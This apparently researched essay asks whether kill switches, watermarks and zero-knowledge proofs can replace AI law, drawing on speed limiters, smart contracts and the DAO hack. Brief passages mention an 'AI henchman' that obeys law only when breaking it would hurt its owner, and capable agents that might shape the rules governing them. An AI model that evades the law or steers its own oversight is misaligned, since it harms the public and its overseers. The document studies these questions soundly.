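# Can kill switches, watermarks and zero-knowledge proofs replace the legal governance of AI?

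## The three safeguards and the tasks of legal governance

Legal governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of a public authority's binding rules and its powers to investigate, give orders, punish, award compensation and hear appeals. A technical safeguard is a software or hardware mechanism that prevents or marks an AI system's behaviour, or proves something about it. Some people expect technical safeguards to take over much of what legal governance does. Others think safeguards work only where the law specifies when they apply and who is responsible for them.

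A kill switch halts a model or cuts off access to it, for one user or for everyone. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output that a matching detector can find. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company can prove a fact about its model while keeping the model secret.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Much depends on where a model runs. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model along a scale. Some developers keep a model to themselves. Others let the public use it through an app, as the image generator Midjourney does, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the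 model. Either way, the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's servers and customers receive its answers but not its weights. Further along the scale, developers publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and documentation, under terms that let people use and change it for any purpose.

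The provider of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, watch for misuse and turn a customer away. A developer that has published a model's weights lacks this control over the copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in protections more easily than a closed model's. Still, people have good reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers to keep patient data there, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt one to it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several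 months.

### What each safeguard does

The provider of a hosted model can use a kill switch on a single user. If it notices a customer using the model to write fraudulent letters, it can close the account, and the customer's next request will return an error. A provider can also cut off everyone. The AI company Anthropic disabled two models for all customers on 12 June 2026 to comply with a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both kinds of cut-off depend on the provider's control of the servers. To stop a copy on someone else's computer, a kill switch would need access to that computer.

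A text watermark is a slight lean in a model's choice of words, too faint for a reader to notice. A newspaper editor who suspects that a chatbot wrote a reader's letter can paste it into a detector from the chatbot's provider. If the provider's model wrote the letter and nobody has reworked it much, the detector reports a match. A missing mark proves little, because the letter may come from a person, from another company's model, or from someone who tampered with the mark or removed it. Detectors also wrongly report some unmarked items as marked, and the share of unmarked items they flag is called the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a school that checked 2,000 unmarked essays would wrongly flag about 20 of them. Signed provenance metadata serves a similar purpose. It is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file, and its main standard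 is C2PA.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model's weights. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applications might advertise a good score on a test for racial bias but refuse to show anyone its weights, so its customers have to take the score on trust. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an early solution. The firm publishes its score with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the hidden weights so that the firm cannot change them later unnoticed, and a proof that those weights earned the score. A customer who later suspects that the firm has switched to a cheaper model can challenge it to prove that a particular answer came from the same weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes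 a service in which every answer arrives with its own proof. Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model, and they do not show that the test itself is a good one. Hardware attestation offers a different assurance, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running.

### Six tasks, and two senses of "substitute"

Whether any of these safeguards can replace law has no single answer, because law does several different things. Six tasks make up the yardstick:

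1. Making a rule: someone with authority decides what people must or must not do, and whom the rule binds.
2. Detecting a breach: someone finds out that a person or company broke the rule, with evidence good enough to act on.
3. Stopping the conduct: the breach ends, or never gets under way.
4. Assigning responsibility: someone settles who answers for the harm, which with AI may be the developer, the business that put the model to use, or the user.
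5. Compensating the injured: the people who suffered the harm receive money or some other remedy.
6. Hearing a challenge: a person who thinks that the rule, the finding or the penalty was wrong can put the case to somebody with the power to reverse it.

Scholars of regulation often reduce any system of control to a standard, a way of monitoring conduct against it, and a way of correcting departures. A thermostat monitors and corrects the temperature automatically, although a person still has to choose the setting. Engineers understandably hope to automate detection and correction in the same way. But legal governance also involves assigning responsibility, compensating the injured and hearing challenges, and a thermostat does nothing comparable.

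Those are also close to the functions that Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University (2026), in *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, reserves for law: defining liability, protecting rights and ensuring due process. Marwala uses "governance" for the design choices, data procedures and oversight that try to prevent harm in advance, and argues that neither governance nor law can do the other's job. The essay mostly asserts this without testing it, but it makes the useful point that legal rights can also depend on technical design. A welfare applicant with a right to a hearing can contest an automated decision effectively only if the engineers built the system from the start so that others could explain and audit it.

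A safeguard can substitute for law at a task in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, it performs the task without a legal duty behind it, even against an unwilling party, so the task needs no law. In the weak sense, it only reduces the amount of law the task needs. For example, if a regulator can check a proof of a test score, it may no longer need the power to seize and inspect a company's weights, though it still needs a rule that obliges the company to take the test. The two senses are easy to confuse, but evidence that a safeguard saves inspectors' time supports only the weak claim.

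The condition about unwilling parties matters most. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which broadly correspond to detecting a breach and stopping the conduct. Fifteen of the twenty relied on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari found them ready only where the organisation running the model cooperated and the user had low to medium capability. Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's ratings. A second rater checked seven of them, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

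A safeguard can therefore accomplish one task but not another. A provider that closes a fraudster's account stops the fraudster from using its model but does not repay the victims. If it closes the wrong account, the customer needs someone to complain to.

### The yardstick applied to a speed limiter

Cars are a simpler example of a safeguard used alongside a law. The law sets a speed limit, which is enforced through police, fines and courts. The safeguard is a speed limiter, also called intelligent speed assistance, which identifies the limit for the road and can keep the car from exceeding it. On 1 July 2026 Virginia became the first US state with a statewide programme of court-ordered limiters, as Boleman (2026) reported in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*.

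The speed limiter does best at stopping the conduct. In a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026), the driver fully pressed the accelerator, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. Fines and license suspensions act less directly. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge who now campaigns for the devices, asked what happens on the day a suspension ends or the driver pays off the fine.

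New York City's fleet manager, NYC DCAS, reported on a trial of speed limiters with about 500 city vehicles and a control group in *DCAS & U.S. DOT Volpe Announce Municipal Speeding Reduction of 64%* (2024). The limiters cut the time that vehicles spent more than 11 mph over the limit by 64 per cent, and by 82 per cent on fast roads such as highways. Over a third of the serious speeding remained overall. But because the city owned the vehicles, it could fit the limiters whether or not the drivers liked them, and without a court order against any driver. For those drivers, the limiter came close to substituting for law in the strong sense.

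Virginia's offenders own their cars, and many would rather not have a speed limiter, so the legislature had to compel them. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, the state suspends the offender's ordinary licence and issues a restricted one on condition that the offender fits a limiter to every car they own. Tampering is a Class 1 misdemeanour, which can mean jail. New York needs no criminal statute for the same kind of device because it controls the cars. A company that hosts a model is in New York's position, while someone who has downloaded the weights is in the Virginia driver's position but is not bound by a comparable statute.

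The speed limiter does not make rules, because it applies a limit that a public authority has already set. An owner can choose a lower cap, but that binds only the owner's vehicles. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the European Commission's technical rules for limiters in new cars, gives numerical roadside signs precedence over any other information in the vehicle, so a software maker's map cannot override the road authority's limit.

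The device could detect breaches well, but lawmakers have disagreed about whether it should. Virginia requires limiters to record every attempt to bypass them and to log the driver's experience with the system for the agency that runs the programme. Under the European rules, the system may not keep or transmit data about particular incidents of speeding, except what it needs in order to work or what other vehicle rules require. The technology permits either approach, so how much an authority learns about a driver is a legal choice.

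Assigning responsibility gets harder once a car has a speed limiter. A writer in The Conversation imagined a limiter that brakes for a lower limit just as the driver accelerates to get past an obstacle. If the driver was right to accelerate and the car slowed anyway, who is to blame? The European Commission said the driver is always responsible, because signs can be missing or damaged and the device cannot always be right. That rule is workable, though perhaps hard on the driver in the example, and it could not have come from the limiter itself.

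A limiter also cannot compensate anyone. Patrick Kepp, a police officer in Maryland, lost his legs after a driver travelling at 162 mph struck him in 2023. A limiter in that car might have prevented the crash, but it could not have paid for his care. Virginia's statute requires limiter manufacturers to carry liability insurance, but this addresses only harm caused by the device itself.

The remaining task is to hear challenges. A driver may have an emergency, or the map may be wrong. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) provides for such cases by requiring that drivers be able to switch off the speed assistance system and to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers can therefore override the system even when they have no valid objection. Virginia instead has judges decide, for most reckless driving, whether to order a speed limiter and for how long, between 60 days and six months. For driving above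 100 mph, the judge must order one unless the court suspends the licence instead.

The case for the weak sense is stronger, though not clear-cut. A judge can now let a speeding driver keep working and driving where the main alternative was to take the licence away. But even Cassidy, who is enthusiastic about limiters, expects them to be used alongside fines and suspensions. As of mid-July 2026, Boleman's newspaper could not confirm that any judge had used the programme. The section of the Code that creates the programme has sixteen subsections, including provisions on certification, insurance, help for drivers who cannot afford the device, and the wording of the warning label.

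## The view that code can take the place of law

The slogan "code is law" comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who meant it partly as a warning. Others have since used it to promise that software can take over from legislatures and courts.

### Lessig's four regulators

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, listed four things that constrain what people do. Law threatens a punishment, such as a fine for driving over 55 mph. Social norms work through other people's disapproval, and markets through prices. Architecture, the physical world as people find it or build it, constrains people directly. Nobody can snoop through a solid wall, and a highway between two districts discourages their residents from mixing.

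Online, software and hardware serve as architecture. A website that requires a password keeps out everyone who lacks one, whether or not a statute forbids them to enter. Architecture also acts sooner than law, since a brick wall stops people when they try to walk through it, while courts punish people after they act.

People choose the rules that code enforces. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) compared the networks of two universities. At Chicago, anyone could plug in a machine and use the internet anonymously, because the provost wanted the network to protect speech as much as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, users had to register their machines, and the university could trace what they did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols, and the difference came from an administrator's decision.

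Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, called code a threat to liberty, comparable to the federal power that the American founders feared. Companies write code to suit their own interests, so a government that stays out leaves them to choose everyone's values. One of his examples was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly reported to its maker what it found on users' hard disks. He wanted the public to judge such code by constitutional standards, as it judges Acts of Congress.

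Lessig also saw code as something law can work through, not as its rival. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements against it or limit the nicotine in cigarettes, and the nicotine limit is law working through architecture. The bolder view, that code can replace law, came later. In *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the lawyers Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes trace it to the cypherpunks, who saw cryptography as a defence against the state, and to the blockchain developers who gave them a technology to build on.

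### Smart contracts and technological management

*Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) supplied the most influential design. A smart contract is a set of promises in digital form, together with the procedures by which the parties carry them out. Szabo's model was the vending machine. A customer puts in coins, the machine releases the goods and the change, and neither side has to trust the other or threaten to sue. He called courts and police "reactive" security because they respond to a breach, and locks "proactive" because they make a breach expensive.

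Szabo was more careful than some of his successors. He noted that a vending machine works only if the money in the till is less than the cost of breaking in. He also gave arbitrators a role in settling disputes, using records that the parties could not easily fake. In 2017, *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, an article in a Georgetown law journal, claimed that blockchains had made it easier to enforce contracts "without recourse to the state". A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority.

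Legal scholars reached a similar idea in a different way. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, used the term "technological management" for measures that limit what people can do, rather than what they are allowed to do. When a drone closed Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, the British government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone to three miles. Others wanted a device that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, since a pilot can disobey a no-fly zone.

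Brownsword put surveillance cameras at the soft end of a spectrum, since they only raise the chance of catching an offender. He put the European Union's proposed speed limiters at the hard end, although the driver's right to override them makes them softer in practice. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) takes a purer example of the hard end from his work, a golf cart whose satellite positioning keeps it on a set path.

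Lucy takes this line of thought furthest in *The Death of Law*, which has an epigraph from Brownsword, "The domain of law is set to shrink", but also opens by recalling some predictions that failed. These are forecasts more than recommendations, and Brownsword has written at length about the dangers. Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig doubt the forecast. They argue that technological management shifts regulation from many users to a few designers. If golf carts cannot leave the path, nobody needs to regulate the golfers, but the company that programs the carts still makes choices, and the law can regulate the company.

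### The argument, premise by premise

Together these texts supply most of an argument that people now make about AI:

1. Code can prevent a harmful act, while law mostly punishes or compensates afterwards.
2. Code acts at the speed of the machine it controls, and officials do not.
3. Code runs the same way in every country, while a court's authority usually stops at a border.
4. Anyone can check a mathematical proof without having to trust an official.
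5. AI changes faster than legislatures can write statutes.
6. **Therefore:** where code can do the job, it can take the place of law.

I think the strongest argument for the view is that code could prevent forbidden acts, which seems to remove the need even for the tasks that software cannot perform. If nobody could commit the forbidden act, there would be no victim to compensate, no culprit to identify and no penalty to appeal against. But the argument holds only if prevention is almost complete.

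It also needs the rule to be the right one, since a person whom the software wrongly blocks does have a grievance.

People sometimes refuse prevention even when it works. Brownsword recalls an American proposal for cars that would not run unless the occupants fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but it failed in 1974 because Congress regarded the car as a private space. The premise also fits criminal law and lawsuits better than law as a whole. Ződi and Bódig point out that much modern law acts in advance, through building standards, vehicle safety rules and qualifications for professionals.

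The premise about speed is true of hosted models. Software can check each answer before the user sees it, while a regulator may hear about a fraud months later. But software also makes mistakes just as quickly, and attackers can use the same speed.

Szabo called legal barriers the most severe cost of doing business across many jurisdictions, and hoped that smart contracts would overcome them. A trader in Lagos and a buyer in Lima, for example, could rely on the same program without learning each other's law. Lessig thought that people drew too strong a conclusion from this. When he was writing, two companies made 90 per cent of web browsers, and he observed that such prominent firms could not hide from a government. The providers of the most advanced hosted models are about as easy to find.

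A zero-knowledge proof can indeed convince someone who trusts neither the company nor the state, but somebody still has to decide which statement the company must prove.

Legislatures are slow, but engineering can move quickly under a law that changes slowly, which weakens the case for doing without legislation. Congress tried twice in the 1990s to keep online pornography away from children. The Supreme Court struck down part of the first statute in 1997, and a federal court blocked the second in 1999. Lessig thought that browser makers could very quickly add a "kids-mode" that would tell websites to block adult material without identifying the child, but his plan still began with a statute requiring them to add it.

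### How far the argument goes when people apply it to AI

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, applies the argument directly to AI. The post is a contributor's proposal, not Commission policy. It discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic offered only to invited organisations. The post argues that an invitation list is a policy rather than a technical safeguard, because an insider can misuse the model and a thief can steal a partner's credentials. It also argues that filters act too late, because they inspect a dangerous answer after the model has produced it.

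The proposed remedy splits the system into a "compute plane", which runs the model and can sit in any country, and an "authority plane", which holds the cryptographic keys and stays under the control of the operator or a government. Every request carries a token that records its approved purpose and the jurisdiction's conditions. The user receives an answer only if the authority plane confirms that the session is authorised, that the answer fits the token, and that the model's behaviour while producing it matched an approved pattern.

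A working gate of this kind would stop a good deal of misuse without waiting for a prosecutor, but it would hardly replace law. Somebody has to approve the purposes, and under the post's proposal, regulators could veto anything the model produces. The proposal also reverses the argument about borders, because the keys stay on European soil so that European authorities keep control of a model running elsewhere. It is still a blueprint. Its behaviour check assumes that engineers can reliably tell permitted from forbidden behaviour inside a model, and the gate cannot stop someone from running a copy without it.

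Other applications are more limited. South and colleagues' proofs of test scores don't settle who requires the test or what score is good enough. The British government's 2019 white paper on online harms, which Brownsword discusses, called for technology to detect and remove terrorist content automatically within an hour of upload, but it also proposed a new statutory duty of care for internet companies. These applications would reduce the work of enforcement, which makes them substitutes for law in the weak sense.

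### The DAO

The best-known attempt to let code govern by itself came from finance rather than AI. The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, about 11,000 investors put in some $150 million, or 14 per cent of all the ether (Ethereum's currency) in existence. The DAO Wiki carried a disclaimer that their tokens were for use "under the terms of The DAO's smart contract code" and were not shares in any company.

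On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the procedure for splitting money off from the fund that let a member collect ether many times over. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the money raised, into an offshoot of the fund. Fortune (2016) printed part of an open letter whose writer claimed to be the attacker and said they had studied the code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. That reasoning is hard to fault if the code was the whole agreement.

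Very few investors accepted it. By chance, they had time to respond, because the code prevented the offshoot from paying out for about 27 days. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), Ethereum's co-creator Vitalik Buterin proposed a software change that would make the network reject any attempt to withdraw the money. Researchers then found that this change would open the network to attack (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016). They urged a faster decision on a more drastic remedy, a hard fork, which changes the shared software so fundamentally that computers running the old version can no longer take part.

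In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could decide whether to fork, so the developers turned to the community. The fork went ahead and moved the diverted ether to a recovery address. LexBlog reports that token holders who adopted the fork could get their ether back without loss. Those who rejected it kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

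Many opponents of the fork thought it violated the basic tenets of blockchain technology, according to the AI Incident Database. Todd pointed out in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that nobody had attacked Ethereum itself, only a program running on it, and complained of what looked like veiled threats against people who opposed a bailout. Developers who can undo one transaction under pressure can also undo others.

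Sceptics of "code is law" draw the opposite lesson: faced with a large loss, most users cared more about what the code was meant to do than about what it allowed. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. In Lessig's terms, norms took precedence over architecture and led people to change it. A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2017), also warned that securities law can apply to such schemes whatever technology they use.

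The sceptics should still concede that the fork stopped an unwilling attacker and repaid the victims without a court order. On those two tasks the community did substitute for law in the strong sense, though through a collective human decision, not The DAO's code. AI offers fewer chances of such a rescue. Ether exists as entries in a ledger that its users can agree to rewrite, but nobody can recall a fraudulent letter that has already persuaded its reader to pay.

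### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that The DAO was badly engineered but the principle still holds. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience and better tools. The DAO held about fifteen times that amount. His advice resembles Szabo's rule about the till. Buterin also called for tools such as formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program meets its specification.

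Verification would catch many errors, but it requires a specification separate from the program. If the code is the entire agreement, whatever it does is correct and it cannot have bugs. Anyone who defends this view and also wants verification has to admit that the parties agreed to something beyond the code.

Another repair is the escape hatch, a built-in way to halt or change a contract when something goes wrong. A lawyer writing for Hacking Distributed argued for one within days of the attack. An escape hatch would have spared Ethereum the fork, but somebody must have the authority to use it. Programmers can require a vote or several keys, but those requirements don't establish whether a particular use is justified.

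Defenders can also fairly ask critics to compare code with real courts rather than ideal ones. Ethereum's users had their remedy within weeks. When two brothers, the Peraire-Buenos, faced criminal charges over their trading on Ethereum, they argued that whatever the protocol permitted was lawful, and Reyes and colleagues report that the trial ended without a verdict. The mistrial suggests that the legal answer was not obvious to the jury, though it does not vindicate the brothers' argument. Members of the bZx DAO had relied on smart contracts to shield them, but a court held that they had formed a general partnership and were each liable for a $55 million hack.

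The reply is most convincing for closed systems whose members join willingly and can lose only what they put in. But AI often harms people who never joined such a system, such as someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned.

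## The view that governance requires law

Opponents of replacing law with code start with the people who never agreed to be governed by code. They can accept that safeguards work, but they argue that even a filter that never failed would leave part of governing undone. They make three separate arguments, from legitimacy, judgement and contestability, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

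### Legitimacy

1. Whoever builds a control into widely used software decides what other people can do.
2. A decision that binds the public needs authority from a source that the public can hold to account.
3. Enacting a law through recognised procedures confers that authority. Writing software or owning servers does not.
4. **Therefore:** a safeguard that binds the public needs a law behind it.

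Suppose the provider of a popular chatbot makes it refuse all questions about assisted dying, in a country where assisted dying is legal. The company has in effect made a rule for millions of people who had no say in it.

Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to explain the missing authority. Hart described law as a union of primary rules, which impose duties and confer rights, and secondary rules, which determine how people identify, change and apply the primary ones. A duty to repay a loan is a primary rule, and the procedure a parliament follows to change that duty is a secondary one. A program can automatically take the repayment from a borrower's account, but this does not show that the borrower owed the money.

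On this view, code can acquire legal force if a statute or a contract grants it. For example, the 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states, describe control of an electronic record as one person's power to use it, exclude others from it and transfer it. Software establishes who has that control, and the amendments give it legal effect by granting a qualifying buyer of the record clean title.

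Defenders of code can answer that users consent, since they accept a provider's terms and can leave if they dislike them. But this argument does not apply to people who never accepted the terms, such as the victim of a cloned voice.

They can also answer that real legislation often has a weak claim to public authority. Ződi and Bódig describe "bespoke" regulation, which officials write with particular companies in mind and keep adjusting in talks with them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act in practice covers 22 services belonging to six large companies. Firms of that size know more about their technology than regulators do, and their influence can compromise the regulators' authority. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires platforms to handle complaints and give reasons for their decisions, but the platforms still largely decide how much free expression to allow on their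 sites.

Capture of this kind weakens law's claim to legitimacy but doesn't strengthen code's, because a company that can influence a statute by lobbying has even more control over its own software. Still, the critics have to accept that not every statute is enough. Their argument also doesn't require much legislation, since one short act could authorise a great deal of code.

### Judgement

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they use open standards such as "reasonable", "proportionate" and "good faith".
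2. Applying an open standard to a new case means weighing its particular circumstances.
3. Software only carries out instructions that its designers wrote in advance.
4. **Therefore:** software cannot apply these standards, and legal institutions must.

A Wyoming statute allows blockchain organisations to be "algorithmically managed". Reyes and her co-authors object that a smart contract can carry out a manager's decision but cannot exercise the discretion that company law expects of a manager.

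Unlike a vending machine, a language model can go beyond instructions written in advance, because it can read a statute and apply it to facts that nobody listed beforehand. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, builds on this ability. It concerns AI agents, which carry out computer tasks, such as writing software or dealing with customers, with little supervision. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few fixed rules into code. *Law-Following AI* proposes that developers give agents a general disposition to obey the law, and that the law place duties on the agents directly. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to use illegal means to reach a lawful end.

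They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its owner, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Their proposal is fairly modest, since they are unsure which laws an agent should follow and would perhaps let it run some legal risk. They think the case for it is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

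The evidence that models can do legal reasoning is good and improving. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. When GPT-3.5 sat law school exams in 2022, its best grade was a B, while a later OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades. Newer models have overtaken all three.

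In one study they describe, which bears directly on the meaning of "reasonable", researchers asked people and language models whether someone who had failed to take a precaution was negligent. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Other comparisons found differences between models and people. Agreement with ordinary jurors is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of how models would judge strange new cases, where the argument from judgement is strongest.

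Some of the hardest cases arise in war. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and one authority quoted at the workshop held that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. A weapon will kill civilians unnecessarily if its standard is too permissive, but if the standard is too cautious, it may fail to fire at a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it.

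So the argument from judgement fails as stated, because some software can now interpret open-ended language. But law-following AI is a poor example of code replacing law, because somebody still has to make the law that the agent follows. Designers may also want the agent to judge legality by predicting what a court would decide, which requires courts. The proposal also depends on new legislation. *Law-Following AI* proposes requiring people to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it in high-stakes settings. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring providers of coding agents to test them periodically for compliance with intellectual property law and to publish the results.

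Engineers may not be able to deliver such an agent either. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, undermines the assumption that developers can build lasting legal compliance into them. The workshop report concedes that developers do not yet know how to make agents reliably do what their users intend. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that laws written for humans may be a poor fit for agents more capable than people, and that such agents could shape the rules that govern them if they help to make or enforce the law.

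Interpretation also raises the problem of legitimacy again. Some judges read a statute by its words and others by its purpose, and when they disagree a higher court can settle the dispute. A company that builds one of these methods into its agent applies that choice to every decision the agent makes.

### Contestability

1. Any rule may be wrong, and so may any decision that applies it.
2. People expose and correct these errors by disobeying and defending themselves, by arguing about what the rule means, and by appealing.
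3. Software that makes an act impossible prevents disobedience, and by itself it provides nobody to hear an argument or an appeal.
4. **Therefore:** people whom such software controls need a legal way to challenge it.

A provider's filter might mistake a researcher who collects fraudulent letters for a fraudster and close her account. A court could listen to her explanation, but the filter may give her no way to offer one. Courts also develop the law by deciding disputes, and Ződi and Bódig point out that courts lose some of this influence where code leaves little room for violations.

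Providers can fairly easily add an appeals process to a safeguard by paying staff to review closed accounts, but those staff may not be independent enough to overrule their employer. Reyes and her co-authors insist that neither code nor contract can shut people out of the courts, whatever private procedure a system offers.

Freedom to disobey is harder to restore, because people with bad reasons can use any override too. Sometimes it isn't worth restoring. Few people would want an override on a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas, and those who think the rule is wrong can argue against it in parliament. The argument from contestability is much stronger for everyday controls, where mistakes are common and a single violation does limited harm.

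Some of the uneven law enforcement that defenders of code often complain about is useful. According to the workshop report, people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The report adds that if software monitored the whole internet for breaches of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, rules that authorities seldom enforce could suddenly have serious effects, even if legislators never meant them to be applied so aggressively.

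Other failures of enforcement are harder to excuse. A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how it was made. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, to describe how companies escape accountability, often by lawful means. Enforcement falls to many small agencies with few resources, while large companies move easily across borders. Companies can also use trade secret laws to hide the AI systems they sell to governments.

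Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal. People dispute whether a company may copy books to train a model, but the copying is either legal or illegal. Veitch thinks the decisions an autonomous agent later makes are neither, because the agent is not a legal person.

That seems too pessimistic. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide, a US district court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and it did not need to treat the chatbot as a person to do so. Veitch's evidence counts heavily against existing law, but it gives no reason to expect code to do better. A company that can keep its system secret from the public can also keep it secret from its customers.

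### "Anti-regulatory AI"

Safeguards may also weaken the law meant to support them. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use protective technologies to fend off regulation. They build on Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the developers of file-sharing networks used code to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes a breach harder to detect or moves the conduct outside the law's reach, from change, which secures a more favourable law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can serve both purposes, and they examine three technologies as means of avoidance and three as means of change.

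| Technology | How it may weaken oversight | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Companies argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, so privacy law does not cover it | Google and Mastercard's 2018 deal to link online advertising with purchases in shops |
| Decentralised training, which can leave data on users' devices | A company that never holds the data says it cannot show it to regulators | Google's 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act |
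| Synthetic data, which a computer generates | Companies can argue that rules on consent and copyright do not apply | Adobe's image generator, trained partly on another model's images |
| Open-source models | Companies present openness as a reason for exemption | Lobbying over the EU AI Act and a Californian bill, SB 1047 |
| Evaluations, or tests of a model's abilities and risks | Companies call the science too young for strict laws and offer voluntary commitments | Statements by OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 |
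| Alignment techniques | Talk of AI supervising AI hides human labour and blurs responsibility | European Parliament documents on Anthropic's training method |

The list contains no kill switch, watermark or zero-knowledge proof, so the thesis applies to them only by analogy. A company could offer a proof of its test score as a reason to keep inspectors out, but Yew and Judge do not document such a case.

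Yew and Judge draw mainly on company announcements, submissions to lawmakers and other scholars' work. These sources are good evidence of what companies asked for, but weaker evidence of what they obtained. Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to leave out open-source software, and the final Act exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. Yew and Judge do not trace how the request led to the exemption. Google also argued that privacy techniques would make it hard to comply with the draft's requirements on datasets, but the final Act contains no explicit exemption for those techniques. For alignment, the main sign of influence on lawmakers is a few words in parliamentary documents, including a statement that Anthropic's method "ensures" that a model follows its rules.

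Yew and Judge also set aside whether the technologies protect anyone. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but it omits much of what a regulator needs to know. Encryption can save a company the trouble of answering subpoenas and still keep its users' messages private. The science of evaluations may really have been immature when Anthropic and OpenAI said so, even if saying so was convenient for them. The thesis works best as a warning. When a company says its safeguard makes a law unnecessary, officials should ask which of the company's duties would disappear without that law.

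### How new control by code is

Ződi and Bódig think both enthusiasts and critics of control by code tend to exaggerate its break with the past, because so much law already acts in advance. They call the detailed kind of such law compliance regulation. It sets out what people must do, often step by step, and usually requires them to document it. Protective rules of this general kind go back to the factory laws of the nineteenth century, and compliance regulation spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s.

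Control by code can develop from such regulation in small steps. Officials write detailed duties, companies turn them into checklists, and software helps people complete them. A regulator may then make the software compulsory. Once the software prevents any departure from the rule, nobody needs to tell its users about a duty, and the law applies to the designers instead, as with the company that programs the golf carts. For this reason, Ződi and Bódig reject Brownsword's description of such controls as "non-normative".

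If they are right, law will not disappear for a long time. But the critics' three arguments also become less striking, because they apply to older controls too. Nobody can argue their way past a locked fire door, and few of a building's users chose who wrote its safety rules. Societies accept such controls partly because people can complain to a legislature, an inspector or a court.

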